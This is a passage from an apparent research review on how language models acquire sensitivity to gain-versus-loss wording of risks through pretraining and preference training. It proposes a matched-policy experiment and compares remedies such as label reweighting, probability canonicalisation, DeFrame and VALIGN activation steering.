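Two years later, three of the same researchers varied the base model and the tuning data separately. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets of instructions with example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They tuned each combination three times, changing only the random seed, and scored the 12 resulting models on 32 biases. Models that shared a dataset should have had similar scores if the tuning data shaped the biases, while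 pretraining would instead have produced similar scores among models that shared a base model.

The scores grouped more clearly by base model than by tuning data. The separation was 0.104 by base model and 0.028 by tuning data, on a measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones. Both values are low, but the researchers also found clearer grouping by base model in six models that other teams had built from Llama 2 and Mistral.

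Their framing scores show the pattern more clearly. These come from Malberg and colleagues' test of attribute framing.

| Base model | Tuned on Tulu-2 (three runs) | Average | Tuned on Flan (three runs) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.66, 0.32, 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 | 0.47 |
| T5-11B | 0.14, 0.22, 0.04 | 0.13 | −0.06, 0.09, 0.29 | 0.11 |

Changing the tuning data moved the average by at most 0.05, while changing the base model moved it by at least 0.36. Results varied considerably between runs, so a single training run could easily have shown a difference between the datasets that was due to chance.

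However, Flan-T5, the publicly released model made by training T5 on the full Flan dataset, scored 0.44 on the same framing test. Itzhak and colleagues used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples and trained only a limited set of added weights. T5's low scores in their experiment may therefore come from this lighter tuning rather than from something in its pretraining that protects it from framing.

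The 2023 and 2025 findings are compatible if pretraining determines which biases a model is prone to and tuning affects how strongly they appear in its answers. Itzhak and colleagues favour this account. Their experiment used example answers and no comparison labels, so it does not show how much preference training would have changed the framing scores.

#### A tendency to answer "no"

Research on moral dilemmas provides evidence that later training can make models sensitive to wording. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models tended to answer "no" even when the researchers reversed the question, which would have changed a consistent model's answer. For example, a model that answers "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to stay silent gives contradictory advice.

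Dolan (2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1 in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The version tuned as a chatbot strongly tended to answer "no" and to favour inaction. The version with only pretraining showed neither tendency, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, so further training doesn't inevitably produce them. Maier attributes them to efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should.

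This comparison points to chat tuning more directly than the cross-tuning experiment could, because the three versions share a base model. But chat tuning combines several kinds of data and training, so the results can't isolate the effect of the comparison labels. The tendency also differs from sensitivity to gain and loss wording. A model could answer "no" to both "Should I have the operation?" and "Should I refuse the operation?" even if both questions described the operation's risks in the same words.

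In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separates three biases that can lead a model to answer "no": towards the word itself, towards its position in the list of answers, and towards rejecting the proposal. Huang tested ten newer models on 20 moral dilemmas, reversing the question and the order of the answers independently. In other trials, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

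On a scale from −1 to 1, where negative values favour "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.91. The word itself accounted for −0.70 and its position for −0.21. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed almost unbiased in the yes-or-no test, at −0.08, but it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 when the labels were neutral.

Newer models therefore do not all share the tendency that Cheung and colleagues found. Huang compared finished models rather than stages of training, so it is unclear which of these tendencies chat tuning introduced in Llama 3.1. A study of how training affects framing sensitivity would need to rule them out as explanations, because a policy that has only learned to prefer the word "no" could appear to have changed its attitude to a risk.

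### Whether training can change attitudes to risk

Labels can pass on framing sensitivity only if training can change how a policy chooses between risky options. Training can do this even when most of the examples are not about risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, tuned separate copies of a Mistral model for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, using about 60 questions for each, and tuned another copy on all three sets together. In each case they kept a quarter of the examples for testing.

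They then gave each model an imaginary $10 and asked how much it would put into an asset with an even chance of doubling the money or losing it. The average outcome is $10 whatever the model invests, so the amount reflects its attitude to risk. Over 100 answers, the original model invested an average of $6.98. The harmless model invested exactly $5 every time, the helpful one an average of $4.98, and the model trained on all three qualities only $1.82.

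The effect carried over to a more realistic choice between a fund that tracks the American stock market and a government bond. Given figures from past recessions, the original model put 43% of its money in the fund and the model trained on all three qualities put in 4%. The trained model was still more cautious than the original when the researchers told both to be risk-loving.

According to Ouyang and colleagues, only the harmlessness questions concern risk, yet the helpful and honest models also became more cautious. This could be a side effect of teaching a model to behave responsibly. But the experiment has no comparison model tuned on the same number of unrelated examples, so tuning on any small set of examples might have had a similar effect. An answer of exactly $5 every time may also be a stock reply rather than a considered attitude to risk.

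#### Teaching a chosen attitude

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, used DPO to train six open models to adopt particular attitudes to risk. In place of a rater, they used a mathematical formula, with some randomness, to choose between pairs of lotteries. One version of the formula followed prospect theory, with the usual curvature and loss aversion and a reference point of $500, so a payoff of $400 counted as a loss of $100.

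On new pairs of lotteries, the trained models agreed with the formula's choices 85% to 93% of the time. Because those choices were partly random, even a model that knew the formula perfectly would have agreed only about 95% of the time. Models trained only to imitate the chosen answers agreed 77% to 87% of the time. In a separate test, putting up to 40 examples in the prompt did not improve agreement, so the models needed training to learn the pattern.

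This is the closest evidence that comparison labels can teach a policy the kind of preferences that prospect theory describes. It doesn't show that labels can transmit a framing effect, because the rater's reference point was a fixed number and did not move between "saved" and "lost". The accuracy figures also can't show whether training exaggerated the rater's preferences. If the rater chooses an option 72% of the time, a policy that always chooses it agrees with the rater more often than one that reproduces the 72%.

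The training also carried over unevenly to other kinds of risk. A model trained on the choices of a risk-seeking formula became much more willing to take financial risks, but changed less on questions about health, ethics, leisure and social life. Training on raters' reactions to the wording of financial prompts might therefore have little effect on a model's medical advice.

Wang and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training by fitting several standard formulas for risk preference to each model's choices. The best formula predicted 70% of the choices made by the Llama 3.1 8B base model and 94% of those made by its instruction-tuned version. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 75% and 83%. But the best formula predicted only 60% of the choices made by a DeepSeek reasoning model derived from Llama, so further training doesn't always make choices fit these formulas better.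 These comparisons don't isolate the effect of preference training.

In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) used DPO to match a model's answers to the person it was imitating. A language model first classified each of 400 invented people as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. For each person, the researchers then used a statement expressing that attitude as the chosen response and one expressing a different attitude as the rejected response. They report that training improved the match, especially on complex decisions.

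The method shows how a labeller's assumptions can enter preference data. Llama 3 8B, one of the two models tested, classed 44% of the men but only 4% of the women as risk-loving. A policy trained on labels built from those judgements learns to treat men and women differently, as well as to tell one attitude to risk from another. A labeller whose judgements changed with gain or loss wording could add a framing effect in the same way.

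All three studies changed how much risk a policy takes, but none measured whether it became more sensitive to gain versus loss wording. A policy can become more cautious under both wordings without becoming less sensitive to the difference between them.

### An experiment with matched policies

A limited search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no experiment that trained matched policies on labels from gain-worded and loss-worded problems. The claim that policies inherit framing sensitivity from labels is therefore an inference from evidence that wording changes people's choices, from the mathematics of fitting a model to those choices, and from the success of DPO in teaching simulated attitudes to risk. The inference would fail if raters judging written advice ignored the wording, or if a policy did not apply what it learned from their labels to new problems.

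*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether an AI judge's attitude to an animal can reach a policy through the judge's scores on training tasks based on numbers and syllables. One comparison changed only how the animal was framed to the judge. When the framing expressed love for the animal, the attitude reached the policy in five of six set-ups. An experimenter could test framing sensitivity similarly by giving a judge the same risk in gain or loss wording and keeping everything else fixed.

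With human raters, the experimenter would first collect labels for the same response pairs from two similar groups, one reading gain wording and the other loss wording, and then train four copies of one starting policy. In the table, "neutral" means a prompt that lists survivors and deaths together. The predictions are based on the 1981 shares, a β of 0.5, a starting policy with no preference, and the assumption that each policy applies what it learned to both wordings.

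| Policy | Training prompts | Labels | Predicted safe choices, gain / loss wording | Predicted gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-label | Neutral | From raters who read gain wording | 87% / 87% | 0 |
| Loss-label | Neutral | From raters who read loss wording | 7% / 7% | 0 |
| Split-label | Both wordings | Each wording keeps its own raters' labels | 87% / 7% | 79.5 |
| Pooled-label | Both wordings | Both groups' labels, mixed equally for each wording | 44% / 44% | 0 |

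The gain-label and loss-label policies would read identical text in training, so a difference in their caution could only come from the labels. But neither would necessarily have a framing gap. Comparing the split-label and pooled-label policies would show whether a policy can learn one from its labels. These two would also read the same text as each other, but only the split-label policy's labels would change with the wording. If the split-label policy had a larger gap than the pooled-label policy, it would have learned the extra sensitivity from its labels.

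Each copy would need the same number of labels, order of examples, β and amount of training. Every run would need to be repeated with several random seeds, because Itzhak and colleagues obtained framing scores from 0.32 to 0.66 with the same model and data. A second base model would show whether the result depends on pretraining. Running the experiment at several values of β would test the sharpening formula, which predicts that halving β doubles the labels' contribution to the gap in log-odds.

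The test problems should be new to the policies, with topics and numbers unlike those of the disease problem, and should describe both options completely. The experimenter should also vary the order and labels of the answers and let the policies answer in free text, so that a new preference for a word or a position isn't mistaken for a change in risk preference.

Counting choices would not be enough, because training can make a policy more decisive without making it more sensitive to wording. Huang uses a formula that separates the two, which can be adapted to this experiment:

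P(safe option) = σ((θ + m) / s) under gain wording, and σ((θ − m) / s) under loss wording

Here θ is how strongly the policy favours the safe option apart from the wording, m is the effect of wording, and s measures how gradually the policy's choices change as that preference changes. If θ is 0, m is 0.1 and s is 0.2, the policy chooses the safe option 62% of the time under gain wording and 38% under loss wording. If s is 0.05 instead, the shares are 88% and 12%, so the gap more than triples with no change in m. To estimate m and s separately, the experimenter would need many problems and an independent measure of θ, such as ratings of each option on a scale.

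The experimenter should run the same tests on the starting policy before any preference training. If it already had a gap, and the split-label and pooled-label policies both kept one of the same size, the gap more likely came from pretraining or earlier tuning than from the labels. The experimenter could tell which by testing the base model as well.

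## Ways to reduce framing sensitivity in labels and models

Developers can try to reduce framing sensitivity when raters label responses, when a reward model learns from the labels, or when the finished model answers. A framing gap in a trained model can come from its labels, its pretraining or the prompt, so a remedy for one source may not help with another. Rewriting a user's prompt can help whatever the source, but developers have to do this for every question.

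### Collecting better labels

A developer should first test the labels for a framing gap, using a sample of mirrored prompts. For each prompt about a risk, the developer writes a second version that describes the same outcomes with the opposite framing. Both versions come with the same two responses, and each rater sees one version at random. The developer then compares how often each group prefers the response that recommends the safe option.

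If raters are about evenly split and judge independently, the developer needs about 400 labels per wording for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, roughly the gap DeKay found with complete descriptions. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,600 labels per wording. Raters who share working conditions may not judge independently, so the developer could need more.

Developers usually can't run this check on data they already have. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items and alternative wordings the check requires. They accept that checking every prompt would be expensive and suggest repeating a small subset, but nobody knows how much checking it takes to improve the data. Some repeats should be identical, because raters also contradict themselves when nothing has changed. In PRISM, the same annotator's scores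 differed by at least 15 points on 20% of near-identical items.

If the sample shows a gap, the simplest change is to describe every outcome completely. In the flood example, this means writing that the wall keeps 30 houses dry and lets 60 flood, and describing both possible results of the pump just as fully. Complete descriptions more than halved the gap in DeKay's experiment. They add little work beyond some extra reading, but they may not remove the whole gap.

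The developer can also show each rater both wordings, in random order, so the rater can see that they describe the same outcomes. Some raters will still change their answer between wordings, as about a fifth of McKenzie and colleagues' participants did. Recording both answers takes more of the rater's time but shows which preferences depend on wording.

Users will still write prompts that mention only the 60 flooded houses, and a reward model trained on complete prompts may not apply what it learned to these partial ones. To address this, the developer can give gain-worded and loss-worded copies the same label as the complete prompt. This is valid only if all the copies describe the same outcomes, and they don't if "30 houses will stay dry" could mean at least 30.

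Raters also need a way to record that they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. The basic Bradley–Terry model can't represent such answers, so the developer has to decide how to count them. In an invented example, 45% of raters prefer the first response, 15% prefer the second and 40% have no preference. Discarding the 40% gives the first response a 75% share and a score lead of 1.10 points. Splitting them equally between the responses gives it a 65% share and a lead of 0.62. Splitting preserves the evidence that the responses are close, but it also counts raters who chose "no preference" to save time.

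#### What balancing can't settle

A dataset with mostly gain-worded prompts will probably contain more labels favoring cautious options than one with mostly loss-worded prompts. The developer can remove this skew by collecting half of each prompt's labels under each wording. The balance has to hold within each topic. If every medical prompt mentions survivors and every financial prompt mentions losses, the dataset may be balanced overall and still train a model to favor safer options in medicine and riskier ones in finance.

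Balanced labels don't show which preference is right, because the average depends on how people react to the particular descriptions.

| Source of the shares | Safe choices, gain / loss wording | Average | Reward difference (safe minus gamble) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 disease problem | 72% / 22% | 47% | −0.12 |
| DeKay, standard descriptions | 76.2% / 52.5% | 64.4% | +0.59 |
| DeKay, complete descriptions | 75.0% / 65.1% | 70.1% | +0.85 |

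All three averages weight the wordings equally, yet one favours the gamble and two favour the safe option. Equal weighting is also a choice, since the data don't show that a person's reaction to "die" is as good a guide to their values as their reaction to "saved".

Balancing also doesn't stop a reward model from fitting each version's labels separately if the wording is part of its input. To discourage that, the developer has to give both versions of each prompt the same mixture of labels.

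### Giving suspect labels less weight

A developer who already has biased labels can try to discount them. The Bradley–Terry model can include a rationality constant, which describes how reliably raters choose the response with the higher score:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(w × (r₁ − r₂))

At w = 0 raters choose at random, and a higher w makes them more likely to choose the higher-scoring response. Developers normally use the same value for every label, and the formulas in earlier sections set it to 1. (Researchers often call this constant β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty on changes to a policy.)

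Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each label its own value:

w = σ(k × (θ − D))

D is an AI judge's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the label. The weight falls to one half when D reaches θ, and k determines how steeply it falls. For the larger of their two datasets, the researchers set θ to 0.40 and k to 30. A label then has a weight of 0.998 if D is 0.2, 0.05 if D is 0.5, and 0.002 if D is 0.6, so the method works almost like a filter. The training loss for each label becomes

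−log σ(w × (r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)))

Weighting labels unequally can make a model favor the response that only a minority of raters chose. Suppose three raters choose a biased response for every one who chooses the correct response. When the two responses have equal scores, each label moves the scores apart in proportion to its weight. The correct response therefore gets the higher score only if its label has more than three times the weight of each biased label. If all four labels have the same weight, however small, the biased response gets the higher score.

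Horter and colleagues used simulated labels in their experiments. They turned multiple-choice questions into pairs of one unbiased and one biased response, then marked the biased response as preferred in three out of four labels. The smaller dataset has 205 questions about eight biases: anchoring, the base rate fallacy, the conjunction fallacy, the gambler's fallacy, insensitivity to sample size, overconfidence, the regression fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The larger dataset has about 29,000 questions from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark. The researchers trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train a policy. Both models started from Mistral 7B.

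The table shows how often the policy gave the unbiased answer on new questions from the larger dataset. Mistral 7B gave it 42.4% of the time before training.

| Biased labels for each unbiased one | Same weight for every label | Separate weight for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased labels outnumbered unbiased ones three to one, training with equal weights made the policy give the biased answer almost every time. Lower fixed weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better, as expected from the argument about majorities. On the smaller dataset, separate weights raised the share of unbiased answers from about 10% to 49.2%, but with only 21 test questions, the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant. The policy trained on the larger dataset scored about as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a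 general test of truthfulness.

The method depends on a judge that can recognise the bias. On the larger dataset, the judge identified the more biased response in 82.2% of pairs, after the researchers used 20 annotated examples of each bias to correct the types it consistently got backwards. For biases that the judge identified correctly more than 85% of the time, separate weights raised the policy's accuracy by over 80 points compared with equal weights. For the four biases where it was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. One full training run takes about 36 hours on two A10 graphics processors.

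The smaller dataset covers eight biases, and gain-loss framing is not one of them. The larger dataset should include attribute framing, because Horter and colleagues removed only stereotyping from Malberg and colleagues' 30 biases. But the overall figures combine all 29 remaining biases, and attribute framing does not involve choosing between a safe option and a gamble.

Risky-choice framing would be harder for this method. Someone who commits the conjunction fallacy has chosen a wrong answer, so a judge can identify the mistake from a single label. In the disease problem, neither choice is wrong by itself, so the judge can't tell from one label whether it reflects the framing or the person's usual caution.

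If the judge treated every safe choice under gain wording and every gamble under loss wording as unreliable, it could create the opposite bias. With the 1981 shares, the reward model would score the gamble higher under gain wording once those labels had less than 0.39 times the weight of the others (28/72). Under loss wording, it would score the safe option higher once that ratio fell below 0.28 (22/78). Seeing the same rater's answers to both wordings would give the judge better evidence.

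Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding what raters said risks being paternalistic. They defend doing so for biases that decades of experiments have shown to make people's choices less rational. That defence is weaker for framing, since some people stand by both of their answers after seeing the two framings side by side.

### Restating the risk before the model answers

Developers can also change a model's input without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues tested probability canonicalisation, which restates a probability in one standard form. Whether a user mentions a 60% chance that a plan will succeed or a 40% chance that it won't, the model receives the same sentence, which gives the 60% chance of a positive outcome and then the 40% chance of no positive outcome.

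They compared this with frame-robust prompting, which adds an instruction before the user's text without changing the text itself. The instruction tells the model to identify both probabilities, base its advice on them and on the facts, and mention any missing information. They ran the comparison on three models, using 32 scenarios from their advice benchmark that they had kept out of development.

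| Change from gain to loss wording | No remedy | Frame-robust prompting | Canonicalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation changed | 34.2% | 22.8% | 6.7% |
| Switched between "yes" and "no" | 0.52% | 1.56% | 0.35% |
| Average rise in rated risk | 0.363 | 0.154 | −0.010 |
| Average size of change in confidence | 0.477 | 0.400 | 0.145 |

The 6.7% is close to the 7.1% of recommendations that differed when the models received the same conversational prompt again. This is expected, because canonicalisation turns both versions into identical text. The experiment barely tests the difficult part, which is converting a user's own words into the standard form. Each conversational prompt had a single slot for the probability, so no software had to find the figure in a long message or interpret a phrase like "it goes wrong about four times in ten". A deployed system would need a reliable way to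 do this, possibly an extra call to a model.

The standard sentence may have its own framing effect, because it puts the positive outcome first. A sentence that put failure first might lead to different but equally consistent advice. A developer could test for this by comparing several standard forms.

For a choice between a safe option and a gamble, the equivalent would be to describe both completely, without the extra reasons to prefer the safe option that were on Chandramouli and Gernand's information cards.

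#### Asking the model to consider the other wording

In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) have the model do the rewording itself. The model answers the question, rephrases it with the opposite wording, writes a short guideline for answering both versions fairly, and then revises its answer. This takes four model calls per question.

DeFrame reduced framing disparity by an average of 92% across eight models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. Framing disparity is the difference between a model's bias on positively and negatively worded questions. The researchers tested social stereotypes, such as "men are more rational than women" versus "women are more emotional than men", not risky outcomes.

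That figure may overstate how much the method would help with risky choices. Lim and colleagues used the BBQ questions that omit the information needed for an answer, so "unknown" is always correct. A model that always answers "unknown" has no bias under either wording, and therefore no disparity. An adviser that answered "uncertain" about every plan would be equally consistent, but it wouldn't help anyone decide.

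Considering the other wording seemed to reduce disparities more than revision alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, asking for a revision without this step reduced the disparity on questions about disability from 12.3 to 2.1 points, while the full method reduced it to 0.2. On questions about gender, revision alone increased the disparity from 3.9 to 5.1 points, and the full method reduced it to 2.5.

### Changing the model's internal state

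Instructions can also make a model less consistent. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models' decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicting personal obligations. They kept the facts the same but emphasised different values, stressed short-term or long-term consequences, or described an action more vividly. None of these changes swaps gain wording for loss wording. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the new description changed the model's decision.

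The researchers first tried telling the models to judge objectively, asking them to reason before deciding, and adjusting their internal activity with an existing method. They report that all three made the models more sensitive to framing. On each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at least one of these fixes raised the overall flip rate above 50%. A model choosing at random between two options would flip about half the time, so the fixes may have made the answers less stable in general.

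Frame-robust prompting did better in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the prompt specified a calculation and the wordings differed only in how they stated one probability. An instruction to be objective gives a model less guidance when the framing runs through a whole story. The two experiments also used different models.

Hwang and colleagues' own method, VALIGN, combines an instruction with a change to the hidden state, the list of numbers that a model computes at a given layer as it reads. The instruction tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull and to follow its core values. The method then changes the hidden state h in two steps:

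h* = h + αu

h′ = h* − Σ (h* · vᵢ) vᵢ

The researchers take the direction u from the model's hidden state when they ask it what values guide its decisions, and α sets how strongly they add u. Hidden states moved most along the directions v₁ to v₄ when the researchers changed the timing or vividness of a description. Subtracting these directions removes that movement from the hidden state at the chosen layer.

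| Model | Flip rate, no remedy | Flip rate, VALIGN |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 21.1% |

Some of the improvement probably isn't specific to framing. Without any remedy, ordinary paraphrases changed 18% to 23% of Llama's decisions, depending on which part of the prompt the researchers reworded. VALIGN's 13.2% is below that range, so it may have made Llama more consistent in general. The parts of the method also depend on each other. When the researchers left out the subtraction step, framing by time changed 45.6% of Llama's decisions, compared with 30.2% without any remedy.

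VALIGN requires access to a model's internal computations, so users of a closed model can't apply it through a chat window. A developer could adapt it to gain and loss wording by finding the directions that separate mirrored prompts. But those directions might also carry information about how many people die, and removing them could make the model less sensitive to the outcomes.

Work on other biases gives reasons for caution about these methods. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, reduced bias by 26% to 32% in two models with about 70 billion parameters by subtracting a learned direction from the models' hidden states. Their tests of judgement covered base rates, anchoring, sunk costs and attachment to the status quo, so they provide only indirect evidence about gain-loss framing. A debiasing prompt made these judgement biases slightly worse. Subtracting a direction reduced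 them, but it also lowered Qwen's scores on 25 other benchmarks by an average of 19 points.

Random directions worked almost as well as the learned ones in that study, so a drop in bias doesn't prove that researchers have found its source. Hwang and colleagues partly address this concern for VALIGN by finding that adding random noise increased framing sensitivity.

### When consistency is the wrong goal

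A model that answers "no" to every question is perfectly consistent across wordings, but its advice is often bad. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish consistency from quality. Their scenarios mostly omit what a user would need to know to decide correctly, so the fall from 34.2% to 6.7% doesn't show that canonicalisation improved the advice.

A developer should check that a remedy for framing sensitivity leaves the model sensitive to real differences between plans. The model's advice should still become more favourable when a plan's chance of success rises from 20% to 80%. The model should also choose a plan that is certain to save 300 people over a gamble that saves either 300 or nobody, however the prompt is worded.

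The disease problem has no uncontroversial answer. One model might recommend the safe option 90% of the time under both wordings and another 10% of the time, and neither would have a framing gap. A developer who removes the gap still has to decide how cautious the model should be.

Standardising the wording can also remove information or introduce errors. If a patient's phrasing reflects a doctor's doubts, those doubts are lost when software restates the figure in its usual form. Software could also wrongly turn a 40% chance of losing money into a 60% chance of making money, ignoring the chance of breaking even. A careful system would restate a probability only when exactly two outcomes are possible, and would otherwise ask the user.

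Keeping the original message next to the standard sentence would preserve what the user's words convey, but it would also let the wording influence the answer. Some of the changes that remained under frame-robust prompting may be reasonable responses to a speaker who seems doubtful. Researchers could test this by telling the model in half of the prompts that a doctor chose the phrase, and in the other half that a computer picked it at random. If the model uses wording as evidence of the speaker's opinion, the wording should affect its answers less when a computer picked it.
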